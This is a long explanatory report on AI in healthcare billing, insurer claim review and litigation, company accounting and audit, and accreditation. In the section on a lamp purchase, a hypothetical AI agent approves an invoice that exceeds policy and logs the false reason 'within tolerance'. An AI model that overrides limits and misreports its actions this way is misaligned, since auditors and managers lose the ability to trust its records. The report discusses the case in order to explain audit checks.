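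A study from the University of California, San Francisco compared physicians who used AI scribes with those who did not. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that the study covered 1.2 million visits and 1,565 physicians at one site. Physicians with scribes billed 1.81 more relative value units a week. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses these units to price physicians' work. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the difference was worth about $3,044 per physician a year.

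The same physicians saw 0.8 more patients a week. Common office visits are worth roughly 1.3 to 1.9 units each, so the extra patients could account for more than half of the increase in units. The study found a rise of only 0.04 units per visit. Its researchers could not tell whether the additional units came from more care, more accurate coding or exaggeration.

### The insurers' $2.3 billion

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* gives a much larger figure. It estimates that about $2.3 billion of spending may be tied to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding, with $663 million for inpatients and at least $1.67 billion for outpatients. The association represents insurers that pay these bills and negotiate prices with the hospitals it criticises.

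The evidence for the inpatient figure is in a brief by its data partner, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). Insurers generally pay hospitals a fixed amount for a stay based on the patient's diagnoses, and pay more if the hospital adds a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication. Wennberg and colleagues analysed claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and by 4.2 percentage points at the rest.

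They then looked at diagnoses of anaemia caused by blood loss among women who had given birth. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, its share of maternity stays rose from 4.0% to 12.3%. Blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. If many more women had been losing dangerous amounts of blood, transfusions should have risen further.

Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) answers that doctors treat many women's anaemia with iron or observation instead of a transfusion. Hospitals may simply have started to record milder cases. The fast-growing hospitals may have been under-coding at first, since they began at 4.0% while other hospitals began at 7.9%. But they finished at 12.3%, while the others were at 8.2%, so catching up would explain about half of their rise.

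One Blue Cross insurer audited maternity files at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions to 23.5%. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of over-coding in the brief because the auditors compared the codes with patients' records. But they worked for the insurer, and they had chosen one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

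None of this establishes that AI caused the change. Wennberg and colleagues infer the link from the timing, surveys of hospitals and press releases about the tools. Their cost estimate compares the mix of complex and simple stays in 2024-25 with the mix in 2022-23, so it would also include any added cost from patients who really were sicker. The analysis they describe covers inpatients, but outpatients account for most of the $2.3 billion.

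### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association, whose members benefit when insurers accept higher codes, calls the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). It says patients are older and have more chronic disease, simpler cases have moved out of hospital, and coding rules have changed. It also argues that AI makes coding more accurate and that people still check the result. An ageing population is a poor explanation for three times as much anaemia among new mothers, but it could account for part of the general rise.

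The association adds that insurers also profit from extra diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members who appear sicker, and the association cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments in 2025. The point about motive is fair, but it doesn't show that the hospitals' codes are right.

Hospitals and insurers at a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that coding had become more intensive. According to Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* (2026), the institute's director said there was not yet good data for 2025, when many more doctors adopted AI scribes. Some vendors now advertise the added revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one that promises hospitals an extra $13,000 a year per clinician.

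A higher billing code may mean that the doctor did more, recorded the same work more fully, or signed a note containing work they did not do. A claim contains only the code, so researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from claims alone, however many they have. A trial that randomly assigned AI scribes could show whether the scribes cause higher codes. Researchers would also have to compare the notes with recordings of the visits to find out whether the visits justified those codes.

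### When detail costs nothing

Typing a specific account of a patient's asthma took effort, so the account was some evidence that the doctor had thought about the problem, although billing rules never paid doctors by the word. Templates and copied text had already weakened that evidence. An AI scribe weakens it much more, because it can write a full paragraph about every condition mentioned, and the doctor's only extra effort is reading it.

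The fuller note is therefore weak evidence to an insurer of how much work the doctor did. If the insurer keeps paying more for the detail, practices with scribes will receive more for the same care. If it lowers its price for every high-level visit, it underpays the doctor who actually managed two illnesses. Digital Health Insights, citing a policy brief in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes insurers tightening audits and cutting base rates when contracts come up for renewal. A small practice without a scribe could suffer most, since it would face the lower rates without having received the extra revenue.

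An AI scribe works from the conversation itself, so a detailed note may be better evidence of what people said than a template the doctor filled in afterwards. But it is weaker evidence of what the doctor decided, since a doctor may think carefully about a risk without mentioning it, and a scribe may record a passing remark as a plan.

Trilliant argues that the tools make fraud easier to investigate because they create a digital record of each visit. This argument is strong when the recording survives. An insurer could sample a few visits, listen for the discussion of asthma and compare it with the note, much as British benefit officials re-examine a sample of awards. But patients may not want insurers listening to their appointments. GAO also found that some products may not keep recordings, so the evidence may not always exist.

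### Cigna lowers the code without reading the note

In October 2025 the insurer Cigna introduced a policy, R49, under which it initially reviews claims without the clinical note. *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* (Cantrell, 2025), published by the American Academy of Family Physicians, explains that the policy covers the two highest codes for new patients, established patients and consultations. Cigna looks for doctors who often bill these codes when the main diagnosis and other details on the claim do not seem to justify them. Its examples of such diagnoses included earache and a sore throat. Cigna then pays for a visit one level lower, which doctors call downcoding.

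Reading the claim takes much less work than reading the note, and a doctor cannot change the outcome by adding detail to the note. But the diagnosis alone can mislead. A patient who comes in with a sore throat may also need the doctor to adjust their diabetes medicine, and that decision would be in the note. The American Medical Association (2025) told Cigna that the policy conflicts with its coding guidelines, which base the level on decision-making or time.

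According to ADA News' *Maryland orders Cigna to stop automatic downcoding, issues $80,000 fine* (2026), Cigna maintains that it follows those guidelines and that the policy affects about 1% of physicians in its network. A doctor with at least five downcoded claims can ask for an exemption. Cigna then reviews the notes for a sample of past claims and grants the request if the doctor billed at least 80% of the adjusted claims correctly. A doctor who billed 75% correctly would remain under the policy and have to challenge each further reduction.

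*Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?* (Hardy, 2026), written by consultants who advise medical practices, says that a practice loses $15 to $75 a claim when an insurer lowers the billing code, and that an appeal often costs more. So a low number of appeals would not show that the reductions are correct. Some insurers also record the reduction as an ordinary contractual adjustment. The practice may then not notice that the insurer changed the code, and even if it does, it will not know why.

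### The state of downcoding in late 2026

Maryland's insurance regulator found Cigna's practice illegal. In the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026), Cigna affirmed that it lowered codes "based on their internal assessment only" and left doctors to appeal. The company agreed to pay an $80,000 penalty and, within 30 days, to stop automatically reducing codes in the state.

The regulator told other insurers in *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) that they must either pay a claim or send a notice refusing all or part of it, with the reason and a request for the information they need. If an audit shows that a doctor has a pattern of incorrect coding, an insurer may demand notes with every claim, but it is still not allowed to rewrite the code.

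This makes the insurer state its reasons again, so the doctor has something to answer. It also makes the insurer return to the clinical note, which should work well for the patient whose sore throat hid a change in diabetes treatment. It is less useful when a scribe has recorded a remark about asthma as a decision.

Under an Indiana law in force since 1 July 2026, an insurer may not let AI or any other automated tool downcode a claim on its own, with no review of the patient's record, according to Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026). The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) adds that insurers must notify the doctor, may not rely on the diagnosis alone, and must let doctors combine several claims in one appeal. Combining claims makes an appeal more worthwhile when only $40 is at stake. Legislation from the Illinois General Assembly requires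 a "natural person" to review disputes.

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine announced that Cigna had agreed to pause its downcoding policy from the day it was due to start. According to Cantrell's article, the pause applied only in California, where doctors had questioned whether the policy was legal. Cigna told Maryland's regulator in December 2025 that it was still lowering codes. The academy's later overview reports that automated downcoding still burdens many practices, and Hardy notes that several insurers have announced such policies in the past year. Doctors in states without a specific ban must rely mainly on contracts, appeals and general insurance law.

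### PxDx and the doctor's signature

Insurers also issue documents that are supposed to reflect a doctor's judgment. When an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, its own rules or state law may require one of its doctors to review the claim. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. A former company doctor told them, "We literally click and submit."

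Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) summarises the central allegation that Cigna used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would total about 100 hours of doctors' time.

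This would be rubber-stamping on a very large scale, and it did not require a language model. A rule that matches codes can be enough if the doctor can sign with one click. Pressure to sign quickly can also come from managers. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) gives the account of Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who reviewed files that nurses had prepared. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which almost certainly prevented a denial. She said her managers told her to work faster.

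Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors used PxDx to deny claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report*, 2025). Cigna argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the patients had not shown any breach of their health plans, and that PxDx had not denied the claims of two of them. Judge Dale Drozd later found that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to sue over PxDx (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

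That ruling, at the end of March 2025, let part of the case continue. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Drozd dismissed the claims for the denied benefits because none of the patients had alleged enough facts. He allowed them to try again, and he let some plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that he let these claims proceed because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. A refusal might be correct under the plan even if no doctor read the file, so a patient may find it easier to challenge how Cigna decided than to prove that it owed the money.

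By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) by the two sides. Both sides asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of patients on 29 October 2026, with arguments over the request continuing until March 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

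### nH Predict and the promise that doctors decide

UnitedHealth faces a similar case over nH Predict, a tool its subsidiary naviHealth used for patients leaving hospital. The families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued in 2023, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override physicians and refuse care in places such as nursing homes.

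UnitedHealth denies this. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's, a spokesperson for its Optum division says nH Predict is "a guide" to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home. Optum says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. If so, nH Predict resembles the Home Office's asylum summaries, and it is again hard to find out how far the person deciding relied on it.

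The court narrowed the case to that question. Federal Medicare law displaced several of the families' claims, but Judge John Tunheim let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The families can win on this point by proving that a tool made the decisions, even if UnitedHealth could defend some refusals on medical grounds.

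A denial letter alone is unlikely to prove that. In the 2026 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works and whether it was designed to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended care, and documents from its internal AI review board. It does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules, so the families will have to build much of their case from evidence about how people used the tool.

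Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the families' account, but new policies or staff targets introduced at the same time could have had the same effect. Elkins extended the search for documents back to 2017 partly so the families could compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after the change.

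The two sides are still arguing about damages. The families want to recover part of their premiums, arguing that they overpaid for a plan that did not provide what was promised. In August 2026, their *Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence based on rates filed with regulators. Their request to represent a class is due on 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

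Some states are acting before the courts rule. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that since 1 October 2026 Alabama has required health insurers to base AI-assisted decisions on prior authorisation (approval before treatment) on the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Insurers must also certify each year that they monitor the AI for accuracy and that it does not rely on group data. The certificate is another document written by the organisation under review. To check it, the state would need the kind of evidence that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce, including who made the decisions and how their managers judged their work.

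## Company accounts when AI approves entries or tests them

An ordinary business purchase leaves several records, made by people in at least two companies, whereas a clinical note may be the only surviving record of a visit. External auditors, the accountants who give an independent opinion on a company's accounts, compare the purchase records.

A company can use an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks through other software, to approve invoices and post accounting entries. Audit firms use AI to choose which items to test, read contracts and draft working papers.

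### One purchase, from order to balance sheet

Suppose a chain of shops orders 100 lamps at $50 each, and everything goes to plan.

| Step | What the company records | What the auditor inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A purchase order for 100 lamps at $50 | Who approved the order, and whether the supplier is genuine |
| Delivery | The warehouse's receiving report, with its count of the lamps | The report and the supplier's delivery note |
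| Invoice | The supplier's bill for $5,000 | Quantities, prices and arithmetic on the order, receiving report and invoice |
| Ledger | $5,000 added to inventory and to debts owed to suppliers | The amount, date and accounts, and who posted the entry |
| Payment | $5,000 taken off the debt and the bank balance | The bank statement, and who released the money |
| Financial statements | Unsold lamps within inventory, unpaid bills within debts | Whether the ledger totals agree with the published figures, and whether a stock count supports them |

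Accountants call the comparison of the order, receiving report and invoice a three-way match. Auditors test a sample of purchases. They start from ledger entries and look for the documents, which can expose a payment for lamps that never arrived. They also start from receiving reports and look for the ledger entries, which can expose a debt the company did not record.

### What a new auditor must be able to follow

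Auditors must also document their own work. Under ISA 230, their records must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained, and the conclusions and significant judgements it reached. ISA 230 is a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board that Britain and many other countries have adopted.

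The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, applies much the same test. Under the amended version of its *AS 1215*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, the audit papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The auditor must identify the items inspected, for example by check number, and keep information that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue. The explanatory notes to *AS 1215* add that initials beside a completed step need proper documentation to support them.

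A three-way match passes this test easily, because a stranger with the three documents can repeat it. The test is harder to apply when the documents leave room for judgement, or when nobody can tell who did the work.

### An agent in the accounts department

Companies usually divide a purchase among several people. One orders the goods, another counts the delivery, a third matches the invoice and a fourth releases the payment. A buyer who invents a supplier then needs an accomplice, and colleagues may notice a buyer's honest mistakes. If a single AI agent orders the goods, matches the invoice and approves it, the company loses most of this protection.

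Using several agents restores some separation of duties, because the company can deny the agent that matches invoices with delivery notes any access to payments. But agents that run on the same model may all misread the same delivery note. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), notes in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that models differ in their capabilities and biases, so one model can catch errors that another misses. The FRC wrote this for audit firms, but it applies equally to a company's agents.

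Separation of duties should also cover the agent's instructions. Anyone who can change the prompt or the permitted price difference can influence every later approval, so that person should not be able to order goods or release payments.

When an AI agent approves invoices, it becomes unclear who signed off. If the agent works through a clerk's login, the ledger will show that the clerk approved an invoice they never saw. Giving the agent its own login fixes the record, but then no person has approved the invoice. The company can name a manager as the agent's owner. That manager can answer for the decision to let the agent approve invoices up to a certain amount, but may know nothing about a particular purchase.

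Many companies would add a weekly review in which a manager looks through the agent's approvals. A click on "reviewed" proves only that someone opened the list, so an auditor would want to see which invoices the manager questioned, what changed as a result and how long the review took. The auditor can also repeat the review for a few invoices. If the manager passed one that was plainly wrong, the review failed for that invoice, even if the log marks it as reviewed.

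The company could rely less on the review by limiting what the agent can do. The FRC describes "authority boundary rules", fixed rules about which actions a system may take and when it needs a person's permission. An ordinary program could do the three-way match and block every mismatch, leaving the agent to gather the documents and suggest an explanation.

British auditors have so far seen companies make little use of AI to approve or test accounting entries. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) says audited companies' own use of technology has had minimal impact to date, but tells audit firms to train their staff for it.

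### Ninety lamps and a bill for a hundred

Now suppose only 90 of the 100 lamps arrive, and the supplier still invoices $5,000. Company policy lets the agent approve an invoice up to 5% above the value of the goods received. The agent approves this one and records the reason "within tolerance".

The auditor can refute that with simple arithmetic. Ninety lamps at $50 cost $4,500, and 5% of that is $225, so the agent could approve at most $4,725. The invoice is $500, or about 11%, above $4,500. Posting it in full overstates both the company's inventory and its debts by $500.

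The auditor re-performs the check on the invoice, so does not need to know why the agent approved it. The agent may have compared the invoice with the order, which matched exactly, and ignored the receiving report. It may have misread 90 as 100, or written "within tolerance" because most approvals in its instructions used those words. The stated reason is false in all three cases, and the auditor treats it only as a claim to test.

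The auditor needs to be careful about what the mismatch means. If the other ten lamps were on a lorry, and the contract made them the company's property when they left the supplier, $5,000 might be the right figure for the accounts even though the agent broke the policy.

A $500 error will not mislead investors in a large company, but the same fault could affect thousands of invoices. Auditors often test a conventional automated control on only one or a few transactions, because fixed software treats identical cases identically. That is unsafe for an agent built on a language model, which may approve one invoice and reject another like it. The auditor can check every invoice from the year against the 5% rule and list the approvals that break it. The list shows how many approvals were bad, but the company will still need to find out why the agent made them in order to repair it.

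Re-performance also depends on records that the agent did not create. If the agent filled in the receiving report from a photograph of the delivery note and entered 100, all three documents match. To find the ten-lamp shortage, the auditor would need the warehouse's own count or a stock count.

### A valuation that no document settles

Some figures in the accounts have no receiving report to support them. If an asset may have lost value, the company has to estimate how much it can recover by using or selling it. If that amount is less than the asset's value in the accounts, the company writes the asset down and reports an impairment loss.

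Suppose the accounts value a group of the company's shops at $10 million, and selling them would bring in less than keeping them open. The company expects $1 million in cash from them next year and steady growth after that. A simple formula for the value today is

V = C / (r − g)

where C is next year's cash, r is the discount rate, which reflects risk and the delay in receiving the money, and g is the growth rate. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 1%, the shops are worth about $11.1 million and there is no impairment. With 11% and 0.5%, they are worth about $9.5 million, and the company has to report a loss of nearly $0.5 million.

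An auditor can re-perform the division, but not the choice of 10% and 1%. Both pairs of assumptions might be reasonable. The auditor can compare the company's past forecasts with its results, look up interest rates and estimate a range independently. Those checks can show that an assumption is extreme, but they usually leave several defensible answers, so the auditor mostly has to assess management's judgement.

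The written reasons therefore matter much more here than they did for the lamps, and they are easier to fake. A finance director who wants to avoid a loss could tell a language model to write a paper supporting 10% and 1%. It could write an equally fluent paper for 11% and 0.5%. An auditor could likewise have a model draft a page of searching questions about the assumptions and a paragraph accepting the answers. The page would look like professional scepticism even if nobody on the team had doubted anything.

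Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider how much judgement the work needs when they decide how much to document. Accounting estimates, for example, need more judgement and therefore more documentation. But a long memo, like a long clinical note, is weak evidence that its author thought about the work when a language model could have written it.

Audit teams struggled with impairment before they had such help. The FRC inspected 116 audits in its 2025-26 cycle and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten the year before. But inspectors had findings on impairment in 49% of the inspections that covered it, usually about how the auditors evaluated and challenged the key assumptions. The figure for inventory was 26%, but the comparison is rough because that figure comes from only about two dozen inspections and was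 48% a year earlier. Impairment has been one of the two worst areas for several years.

The inspectors saw only limited use of generative AI, so almost all of these failures were by people. Firms attributed weak challenge to habits such as relying on the previous year's work and underestimating how much evidence a conclusion needed. Using a language model to generate awkward questions might help a tired team. It might also make the file look better without improving the audit, and inspectors who work largely from the file would struggle to tell the difference. A future fall in the 49% may therefore not mean that audits have improved.

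### How audit firms use AI

*AI in audit* (2025), the FRC's first guidance on the subject, illustrates item selection with an imaginary audit firm looking for fraud among journals, the entries that staff post to the ledger. A tool picks out unusual journals and shows which features made them stand out. Some have amounts that are odd for their description and time of posting. The auditors find that these amounts are correct, so they check similar journals that the tool had not picked. Those have the wrong descriptions, although the transactions are genuine.

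The FRC accepts approximate or post hoc explanations, which estimate how the inputs affected the result without describing the model's internal workings. That is reasonable in this example because the auditors used the explanation only as a lead and tested it against the documents. An imperfect lead can waste an auditor's time or direct them to the wrong journals, but the auditor does not need to rely on it as evidence that a journal is genuine.

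FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the 2026 guidance as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The guidance considers three kinds of risk. The output may be wrong, the auditor may misuse a correct output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even if the output is correct and the auditor uses it properly. One of the guidance's two worked examples relies on human review much more than the other.

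In the first example, a language model summarises a company's board minutes and cites the passages it used. The auditor must still read the minutes. This requirement resembles the Home Office's rule for asylum caseworkers, but here the citations make each sentence of the summary easy to check. It has the same weakness, because an auditor could easily write a note saying they had read the minutes when they hadn't.

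In the second example, a model extracts risky terms from sales contracts, such as refunds or contingent payments, and judges the ones that need interpretation. A separate component turns the results into a score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody reviews the model's classification contract by contract, so if the model misses a refund clause, that contract may never reach a person. The FRC has auditors stay alert for signs of trouble in the unselected contracts and relies heavily on testing the tool beforehand.

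A firm could also have people read a random sample of the low-scoring contracts. If they read 60 and find no missed risks, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the contracts in that group contain risks the tool missed. This uses up some of the time the tool saved, but it measures omissions on the actual audit, where the contracts may be more unusual than those in the firm's tests.

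The FRC also suggests a tool could display its chain-of-thought, with references to the information it considered, so auditors are less likely to misinterpret the output. The references are more useful because an auditor can look them up, while the chain-of-thought may be incomplete.

For tools that perform audit procedures, the FRC expects the audit file to cover the tool's purpose, the data or prompts the team entered, and how the team used the output. For other tools, including those that draft working papers, the team may not have to document their use if an experienced auditor could understand the audit without knowing about it. A file can therefore contain an AI-written account of how the team challenged an impairment estimate, under an auditor's name, without mentioning that AI wrote it.

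The FRC is concerned that excessive documentation takes time away from the audit, and few people would want a note about every corrected sentence. But the origin of the text matters when it is the main evidence that someone exercised judgement. A reviewer who knew that a model had drafted the challenge could ask the auditor which questions they had added and which answers had worried them.

### How much the firms and regulators know

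Audit firms may not know whether automated tools improve their work. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest firms approve these tools, using evidence gathered mainly in 2024. All six tested tools before using them, but none formally measured the effect on audit quality. When they monitored tools, they mostly counted how many teams used them, typically for licensing. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their approval templates, although others included them in training material.

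KPMG's British head of audit quality, Emily Jefferis, replied that judging AI's effect on quality is "a subjective matter". She added that the firm carefully monitored adoption and was close to its aim of giving every auditor AI to use on every engagement, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). No single number captures audit quality, but a firm could have two teams test the same contracts, one with AI and one without, and count the problems each missed.

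Audit firms have since adopted AI faster. The Financial Reporting Council reported in July 2026 that some were using generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, and it plans to review how the largest firms control this use.

American auditors work mostly under general standards that predate AI tools, according to CalCPA, California's accounting society. *All Resources Updates*, from the US audit regulator PCAOB, lists a July 2024 staff report on generative AI based on conversations with the industry. In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance on validating models and documenting their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The board requested public comment in 2026 under a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis.

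King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2025) reports that George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, described a preliminary fall in 2025 in Part I.A findings, the most serious category in the board's inspections. Botic also noted that auditors were using more AI, but the bulletin does not attribute the fall to that.

Banks have detailed guidance on checking models, but it excludes the newest models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three American bank regulators jointly issued in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge" by independent experts and comparing a model's predictions with what later happened. A bank with 50,000 loans can make this comparison every year by counting defaults. A company that values one group of shops has only one case, and a bad year would not prove that its forecast had been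 unreasonable.

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also excluded simple rule-based software. A bank's invoice agent therefore falls outside the guidance, as would an ordinary program that applied the 5% rule. The bank is still supposed to choose suitable controls for both.

The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The OCC, which supervises national banks and was one of the three regulators, says the three plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In a separate report, the OCC named lack of explainability and difficulties with validation among the problems of advanced AI, according to Law360's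 *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

### When the model has gone

Under the PCAOB standard, an audit firm must assemble its final file within 14 days of releasing its report and keep it for seven years. OpenAI has already withdrawn several of the models that powered ChatGPT, which is four years old. An inspector who opens a file in 2030 may be unable to run the model that selected the contracts. If the model is still available, it may select different contracts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

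The FRC asks for the version number of the tool and model, which an inspector can compare with the firm's list of approved versions. Some outside suppliers update their tools continuously without numbering the versions, and a firm using such a tool has to document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable. Neither record would let anyone repeat the original run. In its review of the six firms, the FRC found that only some had a written policy for retiring tools.

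For most purposes, the inspector does not need to rerun the model. If the firm has kept the contracts, the passages the model extracted, the scores and the threshold, another auditor can read a few contracts and judge whether the selection was sensible. An auditor can also check the lamp purchase from the order, receiving report and invoice, which will remain after the agent is no longer in use.

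Repeated runs are more troublesome. A tool might flag a large contract as risky, then give it a low risk score after the auditor rewords the prompt. The FRC lets the team decide whether to document the key points of every run or only the last. If the file contains only the second run, a reviewer will see the low score but not the earlier warning. The American rule on contradictory information is stricter, and would arguably require the team to keep the first result if the contract raised a significant issue. After the 14 days, the firm may add to the file, with a name, date and reason, but may not delete anything, which protects the first result only if the team saved it.

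An auditor who later finds a gap in the file cannot fill it with an explanation alone. The PCAOB requires other persuasive evidence that the team did the work, and allows oral explanation only to clarify written evidence. For the lamps, the auditor can go back to the documents. But if nobody recorded why the team accepted a 10% discount rate for the shops, asking a newer model would only produce new reasons.

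## Accreditation and certification based on submitted documents

Accreditors have to judge broad questions, such as whether a university teaches well or a hospital is safe. No single document can settle these, whereas an auditor who doubts an invoice can look for the delivery. Much of the accreditor's evidence is paperwork that the institution has written and selected itself.

### From the standard to the certificate

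Suppose an accreditor requires a university to measure what its students learn and use the results to improve its courses. The biology department finds that its final-year students struggle with statistics. The lecturers meet, agree to add a workshop, and test the next year's students to see whether it helped. The department now has a plan for measuring learning, two sets of test results and the minutes of a meeting.

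The university gathers such evidence from all its departments into a self-study, a long report in which it assesses itself against the accreditor's criteria. Under the Higher Learning Commission's *Processes for Reaffirmation* (2022), an American university must submit evidence that it meets the criteria, then host peer reviewers, who gather more information before the Commission decides whether to renew the accreditation. A full cycle can last more than ten years, although the Commission's *HLC Resource Guide* (2026) also describes updates, risk indicators and monitoring.

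American students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited institutions, so losing accreditation can ruin a university. The accreditor needs recognition from the US Department of Education. Hospitals and software companies similarly rely on accreditors or certifiers that need recognition from another body.

| Step | University | Hospital | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The accreditor's criteria | Medicare's conditions and the accreditor's standards | The accounting profession's criteria for protecting data |
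| Evidence | A self-study and supporting documents | Policies, patient records and what inspectors see | Documents and data about security controls |
| Outside check | A visit by peer reviewers | A visit by inspectors | An examination by an accounting firm |
| Result | Accreditation | Accreditation, which lets Medicare pay the hospital | A report for the company's customers |
| Who checks the checker | The Department of Education | The federal agency that runs Medicare | Peer reviewers from the accounting profession |

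Under the Higher Learning Commission's *HLC Policy Book* (2025), a university's mission can influence which evidence it provides, and peer reviewers judge the university on that evidence. This is sensible, since a music college and an engineering school cannot prove their quality in the same way. But the reviewers start from documents the university chose, whereas an auditor of company accounts chooses which invoices to test.

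### Checking the system of control

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, studied how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors often check an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself. He called this the "control of control". In the biology department, the peer reviewers would check that there is a procedure for finding out whether students understand statistics, and records showing that the department followed it, without testing the students themselves.

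An organisation has to create such records before anyone can audit them, so auditing changes the organisation it examines. Power warned of two ways this can go wrong. The organisation may keep the audit separate from its real work, perhaps by leaving the paperwork to a quality office. Or staff may change their work to suit the audit, as when lecturers drop a valuable exercise because its results are hard to measure.

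The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described the separation twenty years earlier in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the procedures, job titles and departments that outsiders expect, because these bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. Because the expectations may conflict with each other or with local needs, managers keep the formal structure but let staff work in their own way, and avoid inspecting the work closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

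By their account, the biology department could have an excellent assessment plan that no lecturer has opened. This would not necessarily involve deceit or harm the students, because an experienced lecturer may teach statistics well without the plan. But an outsider who read it would learn very little about the teaching.

If accreditors mostly check formal systems that have little to do with practice, accredited institutions should perform little better than others. Researchers have tested this most often in hospitals, where results such as deaths are easier to measure than learning is in schools.

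### Accredited hospitals and their patients

An American hospital that wants payment from Medicare can hire a private accreditor, usually The Joint Commission, or have a state agency inspect it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected, using about 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over. The study compared hospitals in the same region and adjusted for patients' illnesses and hospital features such as size.

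Among patients admitted for 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected ones. The researchers did not count this difference as significant (p = 0.03) because they had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 to account for testing four main results. Death rates after six types of surgery were the same, at 2.4%. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients within 30 days (22.4% compared with 23.2%), but patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

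Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That conclusion is a little too firm, because their results are compatible with a reduction of between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points, and even a 0.4-point reduction would mean four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Every hospital in the study also had an outside inspector, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and does not show how hospitals would perform with none.

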